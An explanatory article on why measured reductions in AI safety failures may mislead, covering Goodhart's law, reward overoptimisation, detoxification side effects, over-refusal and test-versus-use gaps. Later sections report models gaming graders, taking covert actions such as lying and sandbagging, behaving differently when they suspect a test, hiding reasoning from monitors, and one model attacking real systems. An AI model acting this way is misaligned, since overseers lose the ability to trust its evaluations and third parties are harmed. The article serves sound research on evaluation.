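English organisations sometimes met targets by changing what counted. Inspectors found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The records showed a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few responses between eight and nine. The services also defined life-threatening calls very differently, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

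Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others faced a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys, so they put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals had removed some patients from waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, though apparently without harming their health.

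It's difficult to know how common this was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined. Some later data look more accurate. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of recorded waits, which should be spread evenly if staff haven't altered them, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records.

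A chatbot team could "correct" its results in a similar way without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose flags fall from 100 to 40, a 60% reduction that misses the target. If the team then reviews the 40 and removes 10 as borderline, it gets a 70% reduction, but only because it didn't review the old model's flags the same way.

The government set the metric and the period for English hospitals, so they had less room to choose either after seeing their results. An AI developer often makes these choices itself, and can choose to publish only the most favourable result.

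None of these studies looked at AI developers, so applying their findings to a chatbot team is an analogy. The pressures may be weaker at a company where nobody loses their job over a missed safety target, or stronger at one where a missed target delays a major release. Models can also learn during training to score well on a metric without anyone on the team trying to game it.

### The case for a fixed cut-off

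Someone could accept all this and still want a fixed cut-off. Every decision rule has a point at which a small difference changes the result. If the team requires the whole interval to lie above 70%, that point moves from between 30 and 31 flags to between 18 and 19. A cut-off agreed in advance makes it harder to treat a near miss as a success. It also forces somebody to decide what to do next if, for example, the measured reduction is 66% and the release is planned for Friday.

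According to Citeline's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*, the FDA set its 50% threshold partly to avoid wasting resources on vaccines of little value and to give the public enough confidence to get vaccinated. A published AI safety target could also help persuade the public, because people outside a company can check a result against it more easily than they can judge an explanation.

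Not all regulators agree that the line should be rigid. Europe's medicines agency also had numerical goals for COVID-19 vaccines, but RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, reported that the agency would still consider a vaccine whose interval had a lower end between zero and 20%, weighing the estimate, its precision and the vaccine's safety together. The FDA later dropped its own 50% threshold and asked for estimates and intervals that were "appropriately justified", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. A flexible approach makes better use of the evidence, but it depends on a regulator who can reject a poor justification. A team judging its own work doesn't have that check, so it needs a fixed line more.

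The repeated-attempts problem weakens the claim that a cut-off prevents excuses. If the team fixes only the 70%, it can still make more attempts, change the definition or report a different month. To rule these out, it also has to commit to the detector, the prompts, the period and the number of attempts. Kaur recommends registering such choices publicly before any decision to release a model.

The hospital evidence is more favourable to cut-offs. Large improvements followed targets with consequences, and the best estimates suggest that many of these improvements were real. But the same consequences gave staff a reason to "correct" ambulance times. Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data and making the details of measurement harder to predict. They don't conclude that governments should abandon targets, because the alternatives also have problems.

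Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists choosing the metric afterwards among the ways to prevent gaming. Whether this conflicts with the case for fixing everything in advance depends on who chooses. The team has less to game if an outside evaluator picks the prompts after the model is finished, but a team that picks its own metric after seeing the results is gaming it. Manheim also warns that secrecy can make a system seem unfair and reduce trust in it.

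A fixed cut-off can also force the wrong decision. Suppose the target is a 70% reduction, and the retraining reduces flags from 100 to 34, a 66% reduction, without doing damage elsewhere. If missing the target means the company keeps the old model, users will get about three times as many bad responses as they would with the new one. It would be better to release the new model and keep working on the problem. The team can still use the 70% target to decide whether the work is finished, but it should decide before the test what happens if the result falls short.

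## When models are trained or selected on the metric

English hospital managers knew the cut-off and changed what they did to meet it. A chatbot can end up doing something similar without anyone on the team intending it. If the team uses its detector in training, the chatbot learns to write responses that the detector doesn't flag, but only some of these responses will actually be better.

A team can train a model on the metric by rewarding answers that score well. It can also select on the metric by making several versions of a model, or several drafts of an answer, and keeping the one that scores best. Researchers call the strength of either process *optimisation pressure*. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts applies more pressure than choosing the best of ten.

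### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four forms, according to what causes the measure to diverge from the goal. Several often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because a high score is partly luck. Suppose the chatbot team builds many candidate fixes. Their true reductions average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the measurement adds random error with the same standard deviation. One candidate measures 70%. If the true reductions and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives its expected true reduction:

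expected true reduction = average + (measured − average) × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

= 40 + (70 − 40) × 100 / (100 + 100) = 55

The team should expect a true reduction of 55%, with only about a 2% chance that it is 70% or more. But if the team tries 40 candidates, the best of them will typically measure about 70%.

A more precise test helps. If the error had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the expected true reduction would be 64%. Retesting the winning candidate on fresh prompts also helps, but only if the error came from the choice of prompts. If the detector scores this candidate's phrasing too favorably, the retest will show about 70% again.

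Manheim and Garrabrant think this form is unavoidable with any inexact metric. It's also the mildest form, because it exaggerates progress without reversing it. In the example, a candidate measured at 70% still has a higher expected true reduction than the 45% expected for one measured at 50%.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a model to produce responses for which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose the old chatbot's better responses contained more expressions of concern, and the detector learned this pattern from its training examples. A model trained to get good scores from the detector might write little except expressions of concern. The detector's training examples included no responses like these, so its scores for them mean very little. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem with answer length. Longer answers are often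 better up to a point, but a reward model scoring answers during training may learn to favour longer answers at any length.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when a measure has been correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Good replies to suicidal users often include a crisis line's number, partly because people who write careful replies tend to add one. A detector may therefore treat the number as a sign of a good reply. If the team adds it to every reply, flags will fall, but careless replies will remain mostly careless. The number may help some users, though by less than the original correlation suggested.

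*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the "cobra effect", named after a probably invented story about colonial India. In the story, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A safety team could create a similar incentive by paying a contractor for each percentage point of reduction. The contractor might then look for bad responses that the detector misses and write training examples in that style.

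A model could become this kind of adversary too. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 weren't capable enough to do so, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were. In August 2025, OpenAI warned in GPT-5's system card that models can learn to cheat or trick fallible graders during training, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

### What happens as the pressure increases

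Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a model can be optimised for a proxy before its performance on the real goal declines. Paying people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons, then used the proxies to train a GPT-3-style model or to select among its responses.

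At first, the proxy's score and the gold model's score both rose. With more pressure, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n responses, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for this method equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives:

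| Drafts to choose from | Distance from usual responses (d) | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A team that watched only the proxy would think that 60,000 drafts gave the best result, when 10 would have been better. In the real experiment, the researchers chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which rewards change the model itself, a slightly different curve, d × (α − β × log d), fitted the results.

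Overoptimisation was less severe with larger proxy models and with proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point is a common precaution, but in the researchers' tests it had the same effect as stopping training early.

These models are old, and a reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human labellers choose and what people want. But the pattern doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging the results.

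Training harder on a proxy doesn't always lower the true score. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. As they optimized harder for a proxy reward, the true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. That percentage depends on how much they made the proxies differ from the true rewards, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots.

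They also explain this geometrically, treating each way the system could behave as a point in a solid with flat faces. The true goal and the proxy lie in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving from the middle of the solid towards the proxy also makes progress towards the goal. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn along it, in whatever direction still improves the proxy, and that direction may lead away from the goal. This becomes more likely with more optimization pressure, because the path meets more faces.

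The chatbot team might first lower the flagged rate by removing cruel and dismissive replies, which helps users. Once those are gone, the easiest way to lower it further may be for the chatbot to avoid talking about self-harm, which leaves users who need to discuss it without help.

If a team knows roughly how far the proxy is from the goal, it can stop before this happens. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from an upper limit on the angle, and it prevented the drop in every experiment. The rule is cautious, though, and gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of problem. A safety team that stops early may likewise miss a 70% target it could have met honestly.

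More recent work looks at how much human feedback a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that under simplified assumptions, the true improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is how far the team lets the model move from its starting point, again measured by KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, letting the model move further can't add much true improvement and risks making things worse. Further improvement then requires more data, with quickly diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, doubling the improvement that the data can support requires quadrupling log M, so a team with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

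Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their judge was also a model rather than people, but the result suggests that a team can't reach every target just by training harder against the same detector.

### GPT-5's sycophancy score

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because of it. When the company trained GPT-5, it gave responses a score for sycophancy, using conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, and used the score as a reward signal. The system card then reports how much sycophancy fell compared with GPT-4o:

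| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, gpt-5-main | 0.145 | 0.052 | 64% |
| Fixed test, gpt-5-thinking | 0.145 | 0.040 | 72% |
| Live traffic, gpt-5-main, free users | not given | not given | 69% |
| Live traffic, gpt-5-main, paid users | not given | not given | 75% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training reward, the test scores and the live figures. If it did, the model was trained to score well on the grader that later measured its progress, and part of the measured reduction could come from flattery that the grader misses. Suppose the grader raises no false alarms but is only half as likely to detect sycophancy in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o. The measured fall of 69% in live traffic would then correspond to a true fall of 38%.

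The live measurement answers one objection. OpenAI wrote or chose the fixed test's messages because they could draw a bad response, so a model might have learned to handle only that kind of message. If so, the improvement should have been smaller in live traffic than on the fixed test. For gpt-5-main it was slightly larger, in random samples of responses from early A/B tests, which give different users different models at the same time. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the test's prompts, though OpenAI calls the figures preliminary. It doesn't show whether the grader recognises every kind of sycophancy.

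Training against a sycophancy metric may remove only the sycophancy that a grader can easily spot, such as "What a brilliant question!" A model could drop such phrases and still go easy on a bad business plan, leave out the evidence against a user's opinion, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. These habits may also do more harm than flattery, since people can learn to ignore compliments but can't allow for criticism they never hear. Similarly, a model penalised whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning may learn to stop writing that reasoning down without changing what it does.

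An outside evaluator could test for subtler sycophancy without judging tone, for example by posing the same factual question as users who state opposite opinions and counting how often the model's answer changes with the opinion. A large fall on such a test would be much stronger evidence than another fall in the original score.

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it was still researching emotional dependency, which is hard to measure. The August version of GPT-5 later passed only about half of the emotional-reliance tests that OpenAI built around its models' failures. A large improvement on one measure still left many failures on tests of a closely related problem, though this doesn't show that training against sycophancy made users more dependent.

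The card contains another case in which the choice of test made a big difference. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. On tests that resemble the training tasks, the rate of deceptive responses fell compared with o3, from 47% to 17% for coding (a 64% reduction), from 61% to 11% for browsing with broken tools (82%), and from 87% to 9% for questions about missing images (90%).

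OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions from outside researchers. The model's rate of failing to abstain on those questions fell from 56% to 47%, a reduction of 16%. The results are what we would expect if the model learned most about the situations it had practised, although AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions and may simply be harder.

### Less toxic language and its side effects

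Some of the best evidence about training on a safety metric comes from attempts to make earlier language models less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model: removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its output, and steering it away from toxic text during generation. They scored the results with Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments.

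The original model continued the openings of non-toxic texts, with 25 tries at each. For 44% of the openings, at least one continuation was automatically scored as toxic. With the strictest data filter and an output filter, this fell to 1%, a reduction of 98%.

Human raters also found the treated models less toxic, and the models that scored better with Perspective generally scored better with people, so the improvement was real. The researchers used a different classifier to filter the output so that the filter couldn't simply learn Perspective's mistakes. But they used Perspective to filter the training data, so the metric wasn't completely separate from the interventions.

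After the strongest treatments, though, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the flagged texts from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. A team that kept optimising would have been teaching the model to stop mentioning gay people. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the score further would make the text less toxic to human readers.

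The treatments also made the models worse in ways the toxicity score didn't measure. The strictest data filter discarded 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. The treated models got worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the decline was larger for text about women and ethnic minorities than for text about men and European Americans. It was also larger for tweets in African American English.

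An ordinary quality check could easily have missed this. Human raters saw almost no change in how grammatical, comprehensible or relevant the output was. Even the researchers' measure of how well a model predicts text has a blind spot. They prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of drafts, it can increase the prediction loss per token (a word or piece of a word) by at most:

−ln(ε) / n

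where n is the length of the document in tokens. A filter that rejected 99% of drafts about actresses would therefore raise the loss on a 500-token document about an actress by less than 0.01. The model would hardly ever write about actresses, and the average loss would look fine.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports similar damage from four methods tested on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English, and strong detoxification with another method raised that ratio to almost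 400.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare completions of 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods made the text less toxic than the original model's. But their completions of prompts in African American English were consistently worse, and often changed the subject or made no sense.

The classifiers' training data caused this. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic. A lot of real abuse also mentions the groups it is aimed at, so the classifiers learn to associate words like "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity. This is a case of causal Goodhart, because a model that avoids these words gets a better score without becoming any more respectful. The chatbot team could have the same problem if its detector associates the word "suicide" with bad responses.

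These models were much weaker than current ones, and a modern classifier should make fewer of these particular mistakes. The more lasting problem is that the damage fell mostly on people who made up a small part of the test, so it would barely change an average over everyone.

### Prejudice that tests for open prejudice miss

Training can also remove the recognisable signs of a problem without removing the problem itself. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found this with racial prejudice in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Earlier studies had mostly named a racial group and looked for stereotypes in the response. Hofmann and colleagues instead showed 12 models texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the person who had written them, without mentioning race (described in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice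 predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*). In some of the tests, the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". GPT-3.5's top stereotypes were also all positive when race was explicit and all negative when only the dialect indicated it. Most of the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933.

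The prejudice also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. They gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The researchers concluded that training on human feedback hadn't reduced this covert prejudice and could widen the gap between a model's statements about a group and its decisions about members of that group. A developer that counted only openly racist statements would have seen a large improvement and missed the covert prejudice.

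The effect of training is hard to isolate by comparing GPT-4 with older models, because they differ in many other ways. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the same initial training. Only one had been through *alignment*, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless. Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13%, a fall of 84%. But on word-association tasks, the aligned model was more likely than the original to link "black" with negativity, guilt and weapons.

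When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names that indicated race, the aligned model made the biased association only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random answers. They suggest that alignment had trained the model to interpret the ambiguous words as colours, so it didn't correct for racial bias. The training did reduce bias when the wording made race clear, so a test that used such wording would have overestimated how broadly the improvement applied.

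A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), found that explicit bias decreases while implicit bias increases as models get larger, and that alignment leaves the underlying associations in place.

This means that a team shouldn't assume a hidden form of a problem will shrink along with the visible form, even when the visible form has shrunk by 84%. It doesn't prove that GPT-5 is covertly sycophantic.

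### Refusals and broken output

The simplest way to stop a chatbot from giving bad answers is to make it refuse every message. If the detector didn't flag refusals, this would cut flagged responses by 100%. Refusing 70% of messages at random would meet the chatbot team's target exactly, without improving any of the remaining answers.

Nobody would ship such a chatbot, but milder *over-refusal* (refusing requests the system should have answered) is harder to notice. It can also cause the harm the team is trying to prevent. Someone who finally tells a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't help with that" may not tell anyone else.

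For GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training the model to choose between full help and flat refusal, partly because that approach works badly when a request could be innocent or dangerous. Instead, it trained the model to be as helpful as OpenAI's safety policy allows. By its own assessment, responses became both safer and more helpful than o3's, and the remaining failures were less severe. This suggests that a model can give fewer harmful responses without refusing more often.

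An intervention can also succeed by accident if it breaks the model's output, because a detector that checks only for harm will count gibberish as safe. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *REINS* by sorting responses into four groups instead of two. They tested ways of steering a small open model by adjusting its internal features while it writes. The prompts came from a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as money laundering presented as crowdfunding for a film. REINS is their own method, and REINS-Gate is a version that switches on only when a prompt looks dangerous.

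| Method | Harmful | Refused | Other safe answer | Broken output | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% | |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% | 28% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% | 52% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 71% |
| REINS-Gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 70% |

CorrSteer-A cut harmful responses by more than half, or 46.6 percentage points, but broken output rose by 20 points, over two-fifths as much. With Refusal-SAE, broken output rose about three-quarters as much as harmful responses fell, and the model refused slightly less often than it did without steering.

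REINS and REINS-Gate would both have met a 70% target and performed similarly on the harmful prompts, but they differed greatly in their other effects. REINS changed 26.4% of the responses it should have left alone and lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 40.0% to 35.1%. It also refused more of the harmless prompts that the researchers had matched to the harmful ones, such as a question about how filmmakers build support for a crowdfunding campaign. REINS-Gate changed only 0.1% of the responses it should have left alone, kept the GPQA score at 40.0%, and refused harmless prompts about as often as the original model.

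## Whether improvements on tests hold in use

Suppose the chatbot team has avoided all of these problems, and failures on its test prompts have fallen by 70%. Failures in use may not have fallen as much, because users send different prompts. Kaur lists three conditions for test results to support a claim about use: the test has enough prompts, the prompts resemble what users send, and the improvement extends beyond the particular prompts tested. Running more prompts of the same kind helps only with the first condition.

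### A different mix of prompts

Suppose the team sorts its prompts into two types. In open messages, users say that they want to hurt themselves. In indirect messages, they only hint at it. Open messages are easier to write, so they make up 80% of the test, but they are only 5% of the real messages in which self-harm comes up. The old model fails on 10% of each type. Retraining cuts failures on open messages by 90%, to 1%, and the table shows what happens if it leaves indirect messages alone or makes them slightly worse:

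| Effect on indirect messages | Failure rate on the test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None (stays at 10%) | 10% to 2.8% (−72%) | 10% to 9.55% (−4.5%) |
| Slightly worse (rises to 11%) | 10% to 3.0% (−70%) | 10% to 10.5% (+5%) |

In both cases the team meets its 70% target. In the first, users hardly notice a difference, and in the second they get more bad responses than before.

The general formula is a weighted average:

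overall reduction = sum over types of (type's share of old failures × reduction for that type)

Each type of message is weighted by its share of the old model's failures, not its share of prompts, so a lopsided test isn't always misleading. Suppose the old model had failed on 20% of open messages and only 0.1% of indirect ones. Open messages would still be 5% of the relevant traffic but would account for 91% of its failures, so the real reduction would be 82%, close to the 90% measured on the test.

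A team that knows how common each type of prompt is in use can reweight its test results and calculate the 4.5% before release. This works only if the test prompts within each type resemble real ones. When a contractor writes prompts in which a teenager hints at self-harm, they may be quite unlike what teenagers write.

### Longer conversations and other safeguards

Conversation length can have the same effect as the mix of prompts. Suppose retraining lowers the failure rate from 2% to 0.6% early in a conversation, but only from 5% to 4% after twenty messages. A test that uses only opening messages would show a 70% reduction. If half of the replies in real use come early and half come after twenty messages, the overall rate falls from 3.5% to 2.3%, a 34% reduction.

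OpenAI's tests with simulated users can reveal failures late in a conversation that a fixed script would miss, because the simulated users respond to the model's earlier replies. But OpenAI makes these users adversarial, so they don't represent ordinary users.

Products also have safeguards that a test of the model alone leaves out. Suppose the old chatbot writes 100 bad responses, 80 of them blatant and 20 subtle, and a separate filter blocks all the blatant ones before users see them. If retraining removes 70 blatant responses, the test shows a 70% reduction, but users still see the same 20 subtle ones. Retraining that removed only 10 subtle responses would show a 10% reduction on the test but halve the number of bad responses that reach users.

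The first retraining could still be worthwhile, because filters sometimes fail. But the team needs to test the model and the filter together before describing the 70% as a reduction in what users see.

### Test results beside real use

OpenAI has published figures that allow a direct comparison between tests and use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which allows 27 comparisons between consecutive releases. The tests consist of real prompts that had drawn bad responses from earlier models, which creates a selection problem. The rates in use come from samples of ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed.

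In four of the 27 comparisons, failures on the test fell by at least 70%. None of the four reductions reached 70% in use:

| Content | Releases compared | Change on the test | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | −100% | −14% |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | −90% | −23% |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | −87% | −53% |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | −72% | −26% |

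Failure rates on the test and in use can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on sexual content fell by 41% on the test but rose by 67% in use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on violent wrongdoing rose by 38% on the test, from 2.1% to 2.9%, but fell by 36% in use. A team with a target for reducing violent wrongdoing failures on the test would have missed it, even though these failures had become less common in use.

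Some of these differences may be due to chance. Given the sample sizes, the self-harm rates in use of 5.0 and 3.7 per 100,000 replies represent only about 10 and 26 flagged replies, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a 64% fall to a 53% rise. The rise in sexual content is much harder to dismiss as chance because it is based on roughly 100 and 180 flagged replies.

Users may also have changed what they asked for. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a single model typically varied more from week to week than between releases, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The comparisons are also between whole releases, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Even so, none of the four large reductions was an accurate estimate for ordinary users.

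### Models that recognise tests

A test with the right mix of prompts can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the safety report warns that some models can now tell tests from real use and behave differently in each.

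A well-known example is a study that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers wanted to reduce *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes the experiment. Current models aren't capable of full-blown scheming, so the researchers instead counted "covert actions" such as lying, withholding information and deliberately doing badly on a test.

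The intervention trained models to reason about a written set of rules, including a ban on covert actions, before acting. The researchers then ran 26 kinds of test in more than 180 environments, many unlike the training examples. Covert actions fell by about 97% in both models tested, from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made such statements more explicit. The researchers found that removing these statements from the reasoning increased covert actions, while adding such statements reduced them. So awareness of being tested probably explains some of the fall in covert actions after training, though The Decoder gives no figure.

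Awareness of being tested could produce a reduction on its own. Suppose, for example, that a model acts covertly in 5% of runs when it suspects a test and in 15% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is 13%. Now suppose training makes it suspect a test in 90% of runs and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to 6%, a 54% reduction, but in real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, the rate is still 15%.

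In this example, awareness alone could not take the rate below 5%. A fall to 0.4% would mean that the training had also changed how the model behaves, at least when it suspects a test. o3's improvement is therefore unlikely to have been entirely an illusion, but the 97% reduction may not hold in use.

Covert actions also increased again when the researchers gave a model further training that rewarded only performance. A developer that keeps training a model after measuring a reduction would have to repeat the measurement on the version it releases.

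OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces o3's awareness of being tested to training meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During that training, which used no alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Developers can therefore make their own tests less reliable without trying to.

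*Metagaming* is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model's behaviour. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of o3's ability training and its release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, a reduction of 99%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to stop writing its metagaming down.

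Awareness doesn't always make a model behave better, either. In a test of whether o3 would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Measuring awareness

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for statements about being in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model made such statements in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except on a test of jailbreaks. This comparison is a useful check on whether a test seems realistic, but Beam's developers warn that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

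Researchers can look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognizes a test, even if it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from real ones. For every model, given a random prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it when deciding what to do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless developers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

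A more direct experiment is to suppress the internal activity linked to awareness of being tested and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, with little effect on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than in its tests. But checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. If so, it would make the same check in real use, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

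### When the test was real

The opposite mistake happened at Anthropic in 2026. A configuration error left its models connected to the internet during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be offline, and the models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

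Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements as evidence of what its models believed, but later decided that this claim was too strong. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence that it would behave better outside one.

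Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It then built a simulation of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

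That is a reduction of just over 60%, but it's hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might refuse to attack a real system, or they might persuade themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

Ordinary users would probably not have seen this behaviour, because the models had been told to hack something and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic examined three incidents in depth and found that the classifiers on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three.

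### Replaying real conversations

Developers have an answer to many of these problems, which is to test new models on conversations that real users have already had. OpenAI piloted this for GPT-5.4 Thinking with traffic from GPT-5.2 Thinking, and used it again for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 system card describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI takes conversations that broadly represent recent GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic and removes information that identifies users.
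2. It deletes the last reply in each conversation and has GPT-5.5 write a new one.
3. An automated system labels the new replies, for example as harassment.
4. The share of replies with each label becomes the estimate for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or one in 1,800, would potentially violate its harassment policy. The estimate covers only the model, without other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the rate in its products to be lower.

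OpenAI also checked the method by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies from real use and comparing the rates in the two sets. The rates should have been about the same, but they differed, and OpenAI says its estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

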